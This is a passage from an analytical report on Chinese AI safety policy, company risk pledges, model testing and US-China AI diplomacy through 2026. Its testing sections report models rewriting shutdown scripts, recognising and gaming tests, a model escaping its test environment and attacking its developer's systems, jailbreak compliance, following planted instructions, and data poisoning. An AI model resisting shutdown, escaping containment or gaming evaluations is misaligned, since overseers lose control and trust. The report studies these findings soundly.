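That last entry complicates the earlier finding that Chinese leaders complain about American restrictions only in front of foreigners. Sheehan and Singer judged that the previous edition was written mainly for Chinese officials and companies. It was released at a domestic event, a week before a United Nations meeting where China could have presented it, and earlier work on the framework had led to domestic standards. If version 3.0 is meant for the same readers, the complaint now appears in a document written mainly for a Chinese audience, although the committee also publishes it in English.

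The committee now acknowledges that users can remove an open-weight model's safeguards and that the developer cannot fix every copy. In a state television interview reprinted in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), the interviewer said that version 3.0 draws red lines by naming prohibited acts in downloading and using open-source models. People abroad who have downloaded the weights have no reason to respect such a list, though a Chinese company might well do so.

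### How the framework grades risk

Since version 2.0, the drafters have asked regulators to grade AI risks by the system's level of intelligence, what people use it for, and how widely they use it. A simple program that recommends films to a few thousand people would rank low, while a highly autonomous agent that runs part of a national power grid would rank high. The committee expects each sector's regulator to adapt the scheme and then match its safeguards to the grade.

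The scheme suits a hospital regulator better than someone deciding whether to allow the release of a powerful open-weight model. Two of the three factors, the uses and the number of users, are unknown to the developer at release, which leaves only the level of intelligence. A rule based on dangerous capabilities would need to specify which capabilities count and how to measure them.

### Why a voluntary document still matters

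The framework is not binding. China Daily reported that Wen Yuheng, who teaches AI law at the China University of Political Science and Law, told state television that regulators may use it as a benchmark when they supervise companies. According to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, the CAC deliberately held back from new binding law after its rules on generative AI and kept its influence through TC260's annual updates.

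Chinese guidance can quickly become binding, at least in practice. Sheehan and Singer note that TC260 published a draft map of the standards needed to carry out version 1.0 four months after its release, and that the standards on labelling AI content were in force within the following year. Ten days after version 2.0, TC260 invited organisations to help write a formal standard on grading. The question bank for chatbots took a similar path. Its national standard is formally voluntary, but a developer that ignores it will struggle to get through filing. Americans may therefore be wrong to dismiss version 3.0 just because it is not law.

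However, the parts that have become binding so far concern content. Sheehan and Singer note that political control of what people read has been the main driver of China's binding AI rules, with privacy, discrimination and jobs as secondary concerns. Making the passage on models that deceive evaluators a condition for filing would be a real change.

### A clause in the Cybersecurity Law, and what to do in an emergency

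The closest national legislation comes to addressing loss of control is a general clause in the Cybersecurity Law. China's legislature revised the law in October 2025, effective January 2026, and added an article on AI. Under the article, the state supports research, data resources and computing infrastructure, and promises to improve ethical norms, risk monitoring and safety supervision. The newsletter AI Safety in China called the article mainly a policy signal. The article creates no new duties for developers and does not address particular dangers such as AI-assisted cyberattacks. The newsletter saw it as part of a wider habit of adding AI provisions to existing laws instead of passing a separate AI law. Several groups of Chinese legal scholars have drafted such a law, the third at Nanjing University.

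Xi had asked for emergency response systems in April 2025, and that September TC260 published practice guidelines for AI emergencies. The guidelines give companies a way to classify an incident, grade its severity and respond. AI Safety in China noted that they do not explicitly address frontier risks. They could still be useful to the Chinese and US governments, whose new incident channel needs some shared sense of what counts as serious. China could bring its grading scheme to that discussion, but the scheme does not mention runaway agents and would need to be extended first.

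Work on agents has moved faster. In 2026 a major Chinese standards body published a 90-page report on agent safety that mapped 11 threats and proposed eight new standards. *AI Safety in China* described a shift from official warnings about one product at a time towards systematic governance. Version 3.0 then made agents a separate category of risk and devoted the longest of its three appendices to managing them. It covers ordinary problems, such as an agent with too many permissions or a corrupted memory, as well as agents that start an attack of their own accord while pursuing a legitimate task. Companies have commercial reasons to fix the ordinary problems, which makes standards on agents a relatively easy place to begin.

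### Two Chinese voices in one month

In early September 2026, the CAC publicly warned about loss of control and about risks where AI and biology overlap, according to a September 10 brief in AI Safety in China (2026). The warning carries more weight than a passage in a TC260 document because the CAC decides which chatbots may launch in China. But it does not require companies to test anything, and it came shortly before talks with the United States, when expressing concern was also diplomatically useful.

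Four days after that brief, TC260 released version 3.0. On the same day, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun sharply rebuked Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic (Lim 2026, *China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms*). Amodei had written an essay that warned of AI's grave dangers and also presented its development as a race between democracies and authoritarian states. The ministry dismissed the idea of slowing frontier development as "fearmongering", and Chinese state media called it a "Cold War playbook" (Lee 2026, *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*).

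The rebuke and the framework address different questions, so I don't think the rebuke proves that the framework is for show. TC260 puts innovation first and wants to manage the dangers along the way. It asks for research into shared rules on catastrophic AI risk and for timely action against threats to human survival, but none of its principles suggests a slowdown. A Chinese official could believe all of that and still object when an American company asks for a pause while China is behind. The rebuke does count against any American plan that assumes Beijing is worried enough to accept limits on the pace of development.

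### Export controls on Chinese AI

On October 16, 2026, the commerce and science ministries published a draft list of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with permission. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reported 40 additions, 23 of them in AI. The ministries would ban exports of the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, and of agents that serve defence, core government work or critical infrastructure. They would also ban exports of some designs for advanced AI chips.

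Those items protect Chinese secrets, but others look more like safety measures. The ministries would ban exports of AI technology for generating and mutating malware, and restrict tools that use AI to find software flaws, according to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026). They cited the danger of attacks on critical infrastructure and government systems.

The draft covers the deployment abroad of models that contain restricted technology, but not access through an API, which lets a customer use a model running on the developer's own computers. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) presented the draft as part of the rivalry with Washington. The API exception fits that reading, because a foreign customer who only sends questions never receives the technology. It also fits a safety motive, because a developer can monitor how customers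 use an API and cut off a hacker, but can't do this once the hacker has the model's weights. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) gave the official explanation that the revision is routine and aimed at no particular country.

Wagner and his colleague Erik Lindblad concluded in an October brief for AI Safety in China that the controls would not end Chinese open-weight releases. Start-ups and the government both have strong reasons to continue them. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* says that open models bring Chinese start-ups attention, investment and talent, and that a chip shortage makes it hard for them to serve many users while training the next model. The government gains goodwill abroad. Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* says Beijing may adopt "tiered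 governance", with stricter treatment for riskier models. The malware items could become the first such tier if officials apply them to general models that are good at hacking as well as to specialised tools.

### The China AI Safety and Development Association

Britain and the United States set up government institutes to test frontier models in 2023. China's nearest equivalent, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), appeared in February 2025 around the Paris AI summit. It is a coalition of existing institutions, including Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the industry ministry. The people most closely associated with it include former vice foreign minister Fu Ying, computer scientist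 Andrew Yao and Tsinghua policy scholar Xue Lan.

The association cannot license a model, order a test or stop a release. Its members can run evaluations, advise officials and meet foreign counterparts. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, think one of the main reasons for creating it was to take part in international discussions. Other countries' institutes had begun working as a network in 2024, and China had no body to send. The founders introduced the association to foreigners at a summit abroad, which supports this explanation, as does its form. A loose coalition can represent Chinese experts at a meeting, but a national testing programme would need its own staff, computing power and access to companies' models.

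An American testing institute that wants a Chinese partner can therefore find competent people there, but they may not be able to share a company's unpublished results or promise that the CAC will act on a finding.

### Reasons to doubt that the concern is strong

In late 2025 a large state-affiliated think tank published a broad report on AI safety. According to AI Safety in China, the report accepted that very advanced AI could escape control, but ranked this a medium-to-low priority for governance on the grounds that it was unlikely in the near term. The think tank was very probably CAICT, which published a report on AI safety governance at about that time. ChinAI, a newsletter by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, lists four authors for the CAICT report, whose affiliations include CAICT, an industry alliance and the ministries of industry and public security. The ranking therefore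 likely reflects the view of a fair part of the bureaucracy.

CAICT launched a safety benchmark in April 2024 that included tests of a model's "appeal for power" and "inclination for anti-humanity". Ding found that the update for early 2025 reported only on hallucination, the tendency of models to make things up. This also suggests that the government is not deeply worried about loss of control, since it would probably not have let its best-known benchmark drop the subject if it were.

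China's arms control white paper of late 2025 covered AI, as well as chemicals with both civilian and military uses. According to AI Safety in China, it did not address AI's role in biological weapons or cyberattacks.

The think tank's ranking, however, rested on a forecast that loss of control was some way off, and it predates Mythos and the attack on Hugging Face. Officials who agreed with the ranking because of that forecast ought to have changed their minds in 2026, and the differences between versions 2.0 and 3.0 suggest that some did. The gap in testing has persisted. Wang Zhiwei, an official at a technical centre of the CAC, said in September 2026 that China urgently needed routine professional testing to find poisoned training data and back doors in open-source components, and to measure the strength of models' safeguards. 央广网, the website of China's national radio, published his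 remarks in *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026).

### What enforcement would add

The documents show that by 2026 Chinese regulators could describe loss of control about as concretely as many Western specialists do, so ignorance is a poor explanation for the lack of binding rules. It remains unclear whether the regulators would delay a Chinese company's best model over such a danger.

Outsiders can see the effect of the rules on political content in the stock answers that Colville got, and a developer whose model answered differently would risk its place on the CAC's list. Nobody has published a comparable case of a Chinese regulator holding back a model because it was too good at biology or hacking. The lack of published cases is weaker evidence that none has occurred than it would be in a country with open courts and a free press, because Chinese officials can settle these matters with a private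 call to the company.

In the same radio report, Li Yangchun of the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies described a system in which companies assess themselves, third parties verify the results and regulators make spot checks. If the CAC published the criteria for those checks, foreign specialists could judge whether they cover dangerous capabilities. The commerce ministry may have to address such capabilities sooner because of the export list. If the malware and software-flaw items remain in the final version, the ministry will have to decide whether they apply to a general-purpose model with strong hacking capabilities. The developer seeking that decision may be a Chinese company that wants to release the weights freely.

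## What Chinese companies have promised and what tests of their models show

Until late 2026, the leading Chinese AI companies had promised more about safety than they had shown in public. That autumn, a few of them began to accept limits on what their models could do or when they would release them. Moonshot removed hacking material from a model's training, and DeepSeek set conditions for releasing its strongest models. Tests of Chinese models are less reassuring, because safeguards are weakest in open-weight models, the kind Chinese companies prefer to release.

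### The pledges of 2024

Seventeen companies, including most of China's leading developers, signed the AI Safety Commitments on December 24, 2024. Concordia AI lists the start-ups DeepSeek, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI as signatories, along with Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and iFlytek. The AI Industry Alliance, a trade body that works closely with CAICT, launched the pledge.

The signatories promised to fund safety teams, red-team their models, protect data, and secure the software and hardware the models run on. They also promised to be more open to outside oversight and to research frontier safety, particularly for agents and robots. They did not promise to stop developing or releasing a model that proved dangerous. A developer could find that its model could help design a pathogen, release it anyway, and still claim to have kept most of its promises.

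Nobody can penalise a signatory that breaks the pledge. CAICT did ask the companies to report on their safety teams and test data by March 15, 2025, and cited the risk policies of OpenAI and Anthropic as examples. Concordia AI reasonably saw this as a sign of serious intent, though a company can answer such a request without changing a release. In an interview covered by ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026), Zhang Linghan, who directs an AI governance institute at the China University of Political Science and Law, said that Chinese rules for frontier AI do not require regular red-teaming. They depend mainly on "the ethical conduct of frontier AI researchers and timely reporting to the government".

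Three Chinese companies, including Zhipu, also signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments from the May 2024 Seoul summit. These go further, because each signatory agreed to define the level of risk it would consider intolerable and not to develop or deploy a model that it could not keep below that level. But each company sets that level itself, and can do so late or vaguely.

### Red lines and yellow lines

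In 2025 the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, a state-backed institute that also builds models, worked with Concordia AI on the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, a set of thresholds that any developer could use. The laboratory has used it to test models for seven dangers: cyberattack, biological and chemical weapons, manipulation of people, AI research that runs without human control, deception, self-replication, and collusion between AI systems.

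A yellow line is an early warning, and a red line marks an unacceptable risk. A developer can release a model that stays below both lines, with routine monitoring. If a model crosses a yellow line, the developer should strengthen its safeguards and control who can access it. If it crosses a red line, the developer should suspend development or deployment, a step missing from the December 2024 pledge.

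In the laboratory's first round of tests, every recent frontier model fell in the green or yellow zone. In a later round, false material in only 1 to 5 percent of the training data was enough to make a model dishonest about unrelated subjects. Neither result is much evidence about the far stronger models of late 2026.

The laboratory has the technical skill for this work but no power over other developers. In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), Paul Triolo found little public evidence that it can demand a competitor's model before release or that its findings affect regulators' decisions. It would also be testing its own rivals' models. For more than a year, no leading Chinese developer had publicly tied its releases to lines like these.

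### DeepSeek after V3.2

Critics faulted DeepSeek for documenting no safety tests when it released its V3.2 model in late 2025. That criticism is still fair to make of V3.2, but it no longer describes the company accurately.

The change came after the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which a panel graded nine developers from A to F that July. DeepSeek had fallen from a D to an F since the winter edition, and Zhipu from a D to a D-. The table compares the three Chinese companies with three American ones.

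| | Anthropic | Meta | xAI | Zhipu (Z.ai) | Alibaba Cloud | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | C+ | D+ | F | D- | D- | F |
| Risk assessment | C+ | D+ | D- | F | F | F |
| Current harms | B- | D- | F | C- | C- | D- |
| Safety frameworks | B- | C- | D | D- | D- | F |
| Existential safety | D+ | F | F | F | F | F |
| Governance and accountability | B | D+ | F | F | D- | F |
| Information sharing | B+ | D+ | D | D | D | D- |

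Zhipu and Alibaba did better than Meta on current harms, the category closest to what Chinese regulators check before a launch. All three Chinese companies failed on risk assessment, even though Zhipu had signed the safety commitments at Seoul. Nationality explains only part of the poor results, since xAI and the French company Mistral also failed overall.

In November 2026 DeepSeek paid for an outside test of V4 Pro 0813, its flagship open-weight model. According to Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), Concordia designed and ran the tests and interpreted the results, DeepSeek did not review or veto the findings, and the two had agreed the fee in advance. These terms gave DeepSeek little influence over the findings. However, the "0813" in the model's name appears to be a date in August, so the test probably came too late to affect the release.

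On December 3 DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its risk policy. It names four dangers: cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. According to *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛* (赵, 2026), the company defines loss of control as a state in which humans can no longer reliably steer, modify or shut down a model. Its examples include deception, self-replication, power-seeking and resistance to changes in the model's goals. No Chinese leader has published a definition of *shikong* (loss of control) nearly as specific, and American safety researchers would readily recognise this one.

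DeepSeek says its evaluators will first ask what a model can do, then whether it tends to do it, and finally whether the available safeguards reduce the risk to an acceptable level. For each danger, they will then compare the model with the best models already available. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) describes the three resulting tiers.

| Tier | The model's ability in that danger area | What DeepSeek requires before it releases the weights |
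|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest downloadable model | Standard safety evaluation |
| L2 | Level with or above the strongest downloadable model, below the leading closed ones | Red-line analysis, safeguards, tests without outside filters, and approval by the company's ethics committee |
| L3 | Level with or above the leading closed models | Committee approval, and documented proof that the risk stays well short of a red line |

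The red lines draw on version 2.0 of the Shanghai framework, so at least one large developer has now used it. Permission to run a model on DeepSeek's own servers no longer includes permission to release its weights, and the staff who evaluate a model must be independent of those who manage its release.

The policy depends heavily on DeepSeek's own judgement, though. It sets no fixed numerical limits, and the company does not promise to publish its full analysis of an L3 model. 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, reports that the ethics committee's seven or more members come from inside the company, including its product and operations teams. They call in outside experts only when they see a need. Every future release must come with a statement of the risks DeepSeek evaluated and its reasons for publishing, a promise that is easy to check.

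### What the testers found

In a shutdown test, the tester typically gives a model a job to finish on a computer where a script will switch the model off, and watches whether the model interferes with the script. V4 Pro rewrote the script in 40 percent of cases without DeepSeek's filters and in 12 percent with them, according to 范 (2026), in *DeepSeek無護欄 4成改寫關機腳本*. A month earlier, another Chinese group reported much the same weakness in what was then DeepSeek's latest model. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reports that the model had stronger controls than earlier versions but could disable shutdown software and exploit gaps in monitoring.

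The evidence doesn't support interpreting the 40 percent rate as a sign that V4 Pro was trying to preserve itself. Concordia found that the model had limited ability to copy itself, improve itself or act covertly for long. It also found that the model fairly often recognized it was being tested, especially in the shutdown trials, and sometimes searched for the answers or exploited flaws in the test setup. A model that recognizes a test may behave better than usual because it expects to be observed, or it may treat the shutdown script as part of a puzzle to solve. The result does show that DeepSeek had not trained the model to avoid interfering with its own shutdown.

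Concordia found that V4 Pro trailed the best open and closed models in every area of misuse it tested. The model could help a user find and exploit software flaws, but could not carry out a complete attack on a real target by itself. It beat the human baseline on some biological tests, such as working out why a laboratory experiment had failed.

Under DeepSeek's new tiers, a model that trails the best downloadable rival in every area falls in L1, so V4 Pro would probably have needed neither a red-line analysis nor the committee's approval. The tiers sort models by ability, but whether a model rewrites a shutdown script depends mostly on its tendencies, so DeepSeek's evaluators would have to catch that behavior with their second question.

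Concordia has been testing the wider field since 2025 through its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform, which covers 15 developers from several countries. It gives each model a risk index for cyberattack, biology, chemistry and loss of control. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* reports that the highest index any model had reached rose in a year by 31 percent for cyberattack, 38 percent for biology, 17 percent for chemistry and 50 percent for loss of control. Because this record can never fall, its rise doesn't show whether the typical model became riskier. The indices of the GPT and Claude families stayed low throughout, while those of DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and MiniMax spiked early and then declined.

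Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported that in the first quarter of 2026, safeguards against misuse improved while safety against loss of control stagnated. One likely reason is that developers know how to train models to refuse requests, and Chinese developers have to do so because the regulator counts refusals before a launch. That training doesn't stop a model from quietly editing its shutdown script when no one has asked it to, because there is no request to refuse. The August update reported that risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. Some of that increase may come from changes in the tests, since Concordia launched a new version of the platform in July.

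Concordia helped write the red lines, tested DeepSeek's model for a fee, and publishes the newsletter through which many foreigners learn about Chinese AI safety. Its findings did not flatter its client, but more independent testers would make them easier to trust.

In July 2025, CAICT, an institute under the industry ministry, tested 15 open coding models: nine from Alibaba, four from Zhipu and two from DeepSeek. It rated one model controllable risk, three low risk, nine medium risk and two high risk. AI Safety in China reported that people without expertise got working attack code in 32.7 percent of attempts, and that 9.5 percent of the outputs could do real harm without changes. When the testers asked models to rewrite existing code for malicious purposes, the models resisted only 53.7 percent of the time.

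Jeffrey Ding had concluded that CAICT's benchmark was narrowing to focus on hallucination, but he later wrote that he had been wrong and had missed the coding assessments. The institute evidently takes cyberattacks seriously. It has not published comparable tests for loss of control, so it is still reasonable to argue that it gives that danger a low priority, though the evidence is weaker than before.

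CAICT invites companies to register for its evaluations, and in 2026 it planned to run tests in June and July and then issue certificates. It leaves most company names out of its published results. This probably makes companies more willing to take part, but it means foreign governments cannot tell which models did badly.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Commerce Department, has also tested Chinese models. In September 2025 it reported that DeepSeek's most secure model at the time complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, a trick for getting around a model's refusals. The American models tested for comparison complied with 8 percent. Agents built on the DeepSeek model were also 12 times as likely as those built on American models to follow malicious instructions planted in the material they were working on. These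 gaps are too large to dismiss as bias, although the Commerce Department also restricts chip sales to China and promotes American AI. The models the center tested are now several generations old.

Chinese laboratories test less than American ones. Several people at the Shanghai conference in July told Alvin Wang Graylin that American chip restrictions leave Chinese companies too little computing power for safety work. But they also have other reasons to want the restrictions lifted, and Concordia tested V4 Pro from outside over an ordinary API connection. Graylin's own impression was that most Chinese laboratories treat safety as a matter of compliance and give loss of control little priority.

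### Why open weights make this harder

A company that hosts a chatbot trains the model to refuse dangerous requests and runs filters on its servers that check users' prompts and the model's answers. Someone who downloads the model's weights gets the trained refusals, which a skilled user can remove, but not the filters.

When Concordia attacked V4 Pro with jailbreaks that adapted to its answers, the model's safety scores fell by about 40 to 65 points out of 100. DeepSeek's filters raised its resistance by 18.2 to 47.3 points, with the largest gain in biology. An ordinary customer on the website therefore gets a moderately well-protected model, but a criminal can run it on his own computers without the filters. His copy could be less safe than the test results suggest, because Concordia tested the model through the API, as DeepSeek had trained it.

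American critics see a security threat in Chinese companies' release of model weights. *Red Lines* (2026), a report by the Center for a New American Security in Washington, counts at least seven Chinese developers with formidable models and objects that they release the weights. Hall (2026), in *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety*, argues more broadly that a safety policy built on the developer's own controls has little effect on a model once its weights are released.

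Chinese companies reply that openness also helps defenders. Moonshot argues, in *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model*, that open weights let more organisations inspect and repair their own software, including old systems that get little attention. DeepSeek adds that outsiders can examine how an open model behaves. The attack on Hugging Face is a good example of openness helping defenders. Kristy Loke, another contributor to Graylin and colleagues' report, points out that the company's defenders turned to Zhipu's open GLM-5.2 after a closed American model refused to help.

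This argument is strong for software, where a defender who finds a flaw first can fix it, and the fix can reach millions of computers in days. It is much weaker for biology, where a new vaccine takes months at best. A release policy that accounted for this difference would be stricter about biological ability than about hacking, but DeepSeek's tiers treat the two alike.

Other reasons for openness are commercial, and they differ between and within companies. Technicians at Moonshot told a visitor that its researchers favoured open release while its marketing team wanted the stronger revenue of a closed model, according to *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all* in The Strategist. The heads of Chinese laboratories told Graylin that no official had pressed them to close their models, and described Alibaba's decision to keep some of its models closed as a business choice. Beijing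 has tolerated open release so far, and Tech Policy Press infers from the open distribution of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 that officials did not consider any of them an unacceptable risk.

### Holding abilities back

A company that wants to publish a model's weights without helping hackers can try to keep the model from learning hacking skills. Users can undo a trained refusal fairly easily, but they would have to teach the model a skill it never learned. Moonshot tried this approach with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it announced on October 23, 2026. It removed cyber-related data from the training text and from the practice environments where the model later learned by trial and error, but kept the general programming material.

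Moonshot also trained a version without the cuts, so their effect can be measured. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the scores on the company's own test of exploiting real software flaws.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, released in July | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
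| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the cuts | 90.5% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 percent, and reversed only about a sixth of its gain on K3. Much of hacking is ordinary programming applied to someone else's computer, so a company that wants an excellent coding model will probably end up with one that is also good at hacking.

The cuts left K3.1 Pro worse at hacking than DeepSeek's model, when it would otherwise have been better. Moonshot said it did not want to release open weights "that would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", and by its own measurements it did not.

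DeepSeek's tiers follow a similar logic. If a dangerous model is already free to download, releasing a slightly weaker one adds little danger. That is a sensible reason to release it, but the standard loosens whenever anyone releases a stronger model. A model that solved 80 percent of Moonshot's tasks would have been far ahead of Kimi K3 in July. By late October it would have trailed V4.1-Flash, and DeepSeek could have placed it in its lowest tier for hacking. One careless developer, in any country, could loosen the standard for the rest. Only a fixed red line prevents this, and DeepSeek does not apply its red-line analysis to the lowest tier.

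Other companies' actions are harder to measure. Zhipu released GLM-5.3 in stages in September, which can give a developer time to find problems before taking an irreversible step. ByteDance had set up a new safety department by mid-October. The department would matter a good deal if it has the authority to delay a launch, but would add little if it only prepares filings for the regulator.

In December, MiniMax unveiled M4, an open-weight model. The company reported that M4 had broken published encryption schemes that had no publicly known breaks. During MiniMax's own tests, the model had also escaped from its isolated test environment and attacked the company's infrastructure. MiniMax restricted some of these abilities in the public version, according to Ma (2026), in *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters*, an article in the state-run Global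 Times.

These tests don't measure a company's motives. A bad score may come from a careless laboratory or from an honest one that let the testers in. DeepSeek's 40 percent result is public because the company paid for the test and accepted terms that a company interested only in publicity would probably have refused. Even a company that makes a real sacrifice for safety can be doing so because it fears the regulator rather than the technology.

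In Moonshot's case both are plausible. It announced its cuts a week after the government proposed export controls on AI tools for making malware. A week is too short to retrain a large model, so the proposal cannot have caused them. But news agencies had been reporting since July that Beijing was considering limits on exports of advanced models, and Moonshot, which earns money abroad, had good reason to prepare. If that was the motive, Moonshot will keep the cuts only while the government remains interested in such limits.

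MiniMax's restrictions are also ambiguous because the company plans to give the withheld abilities to a small group of approved research institutions, all of them in China. An American official could interpret this as a responsible developer keeping a weapon away from criminals, or as a Chinese company reserving one for its own country. The official could not tell which is right from M4's test scores, because they would be the same in both cases.

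## What the two governments have agreed since 2024

Between May 2024 and November 2026, the Chinese and American governments put three agreements about AI on record. They affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, set up a dialogue on AI risk, and promised to open an incident channel. None of these is legally binding. In an interview, an American official also described a broader understanding about humans in military decisions, but nobody has published a text.

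### Geneva, May 2024

The first official talks on AI took place in Geneva on May 14, 2024, following an understanding between President Joe Biden and Xi in San Francisco. The White House National Security Council and the State Department led the American team. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) describes that team as technical experts under Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department. It says that China sent political and foreign policy officials, and that the discussion drifted into politics and trade as a result.

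The Chinese side included people from technical ministries and the CAC who knew the subject, but it put diplomats in charge of them. Geopolitechs suggests this was because the foreign ministry saw AI much as it had seen climate change, as a subject on which visible cooperation between rivals could steady the whole relationship. The Americans, by contrast, wanted a specialised channel for managing risk.

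If that is right, the mismatch in Geneva was a symptom of the two governments' different priorities. Chinese diplomats objected strongly to American restrictions on chips because their government wanted them to, and a delegation of Chinese engineers would probably have been told to do the same. The Americans raised the misuse of AI, including by China, but gave no details in public. The two sides also disagreed about global rules for AI. China wanted the United Nations to have the central role, while the Americans avoided words such as "rules" and "standards" and spoke of building a "global consensus".

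The governments issued no joint statement and announced no project, and each wrote its own summary. The Americans called the talks "candid and constructive", the Chinese called them "in-depth, professional, and constructive", and both wanted to continue. Outsiders still cannot say with confidence what the officials mostly discussed. MacCarthy and Schonander describe a meeting focused on military uses of AI, but Geopolitechs's account of the two summaries mentions no military item.

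### The nuclear statement of November 2024

Six months later, Biden and Xi met for the last time during Biden's presidency, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Lima. They affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". According to Geopolitechs, this was the first time the two countries' leaders had confirmed in formal political language that AI should not decide on a nuclear strike.

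The sentence covers only the decision to use a weapon. Both militaries remain free to have AI read satellite images, warn of incoming missiles or suggest targets, provided a person makes the final decision. A commander with six minutes to act on a computer's warning is formally in control, but may have little choice except to believe it. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua CISS considers a total ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic. He proposes more detailed rules for assessing and controlling the risk in remarks collected in *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, an issue of the AI Safety in China newsletter. He would also like Britain, France and Russia to join.

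MacCarthy and Schonander point out that neither president made his restraint conditional on the other's. Each government already thought the policy wise for its own reasons, and the diplomats negotiated only when and where to announce it. The statement is therefore weak evidence of sincerity. It required no concession from a government that did not want to let a computer launch its missiles, and a government that secretly wanted to could have made the same statement, because neither side can inspect the other's command system.

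I still rate it above most of the speeches. It rules out automating a specific act, so a later leader who wanted to do that would have to go back on a public statement. Two years later, under a different American president, Chinese scholars such as Sun also treat it as a settled consensus to build on.

The AI Safety in China newsletter credits the Geneva meeting with producing the Lima statement. This is plausible, because the meeting came first and officials who have already met find it easier to draft a statement together. But if both governments already held the policy, they might have announced it in Lima without meeting in Geneva.

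### Two years without talks

An earlier Geopolitechs article reported that the two governments agreed after Geneva to hold a second round of talks. The second round never took place. Trump took office two months after the Lima summit, and his administration showed little enthusiasm for talks on AI safety. When American and Chinese officials discussed AI at all, they mostly argued about chips and computing power.

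Trade took up most of the remaining attention. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, Junmin Wang of the University of Memphis calls the two countries' confrontations in the spring of 2025 "dizzying". The two countries reached a truce when Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, that October. In the same collection, Paul Triolo says the core of the truce was a pledge that neither side would take steps the other saw as a major escalation, above all American controls on chips and Chinese controls on rare earths.

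The Geneva talks also produced very little that could outlast a change of president. The officials set up no permanent office and assigned no tasks with deadlines, so the dialogue could continue only while the leaders wanted it to. For most of 2025, the American president did not want to continue it.

### What Mythos changed

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos had found previously unknown software flaws and that it would not release the model to the public. Such flaws are valuable to attackers because the software's makers have had no chance to fix them. Anthropic instead gave selected organisations access through Project Glasswing, so that they could find and fix their own flaws first. The project grew to 150 organisations in 15 countries. None was Chinese, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, turned down a Chinese think tank that asked for access.

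Chinese officials at first saw Mythos as American hype or a pretext to restrict Chinese access to technology, according to a DigiChina piece on the summit by Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute. Later they began to worry that American companies could build powerful hacking tools and keep them from China, while Chinese telephone networks, infrastructure and logistics stayed exposed. Companies in Project Glasswing could use Mythos to search their own systems for security holes, but Chinese telecoms operators had to find the same holes without it before someone else did.

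Bessent told CNBC in May that Mythos was a "step function jump" in power, and that he expected similar jumps from OpenAI and Google within months. He feared that criminals or terrorists would get hold of such models. Both governments were thinking about cyberattacks but had different attackers in mind, so they could easily agree to discuss the danger and still disagree about who should have the models.

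The disagreement showed within weeks. On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a safeguarded version of the model. Three days later, the American government ordered the company to restrict foreign access to Fable and Mythos, and Anthropic withdrew Fable from the public altogether. The government has since lifted the controls on Fable 5, but it still limits the stronger Mythos 5 to approved American users. Washington had reasons unrelated to the talks, but a Chinese official who already held the fear Lee describes would have seen it come true.

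MacCarthy and Schonander call the Mythos announcement the turning point that brought the governments back to talks. Lee says more cautiously that it drove the momentum "at least partly", which seems right to me. In January, Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences had publicly asked for official talks to resume, and in February former vice foreign minister Fu Ying had urged cooperation on catastrophic AI risks. Both spoke before anyone outside Anthropic's circle had heard of the model's results. Trump's visit to Beijing would very likely have gone ahead without Mythos, but Mythos probably moved AI risk up the agenda and shifted the discussion from general principles to hacking.

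### Beijing, May 2026

Trump and Xi met in Beijing in mid-May. The White House's summary, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), covers rare earths, beef, poultry, 200 Boeing aircraft and at least $17 billion a year in farm goods, but does not mention AI.

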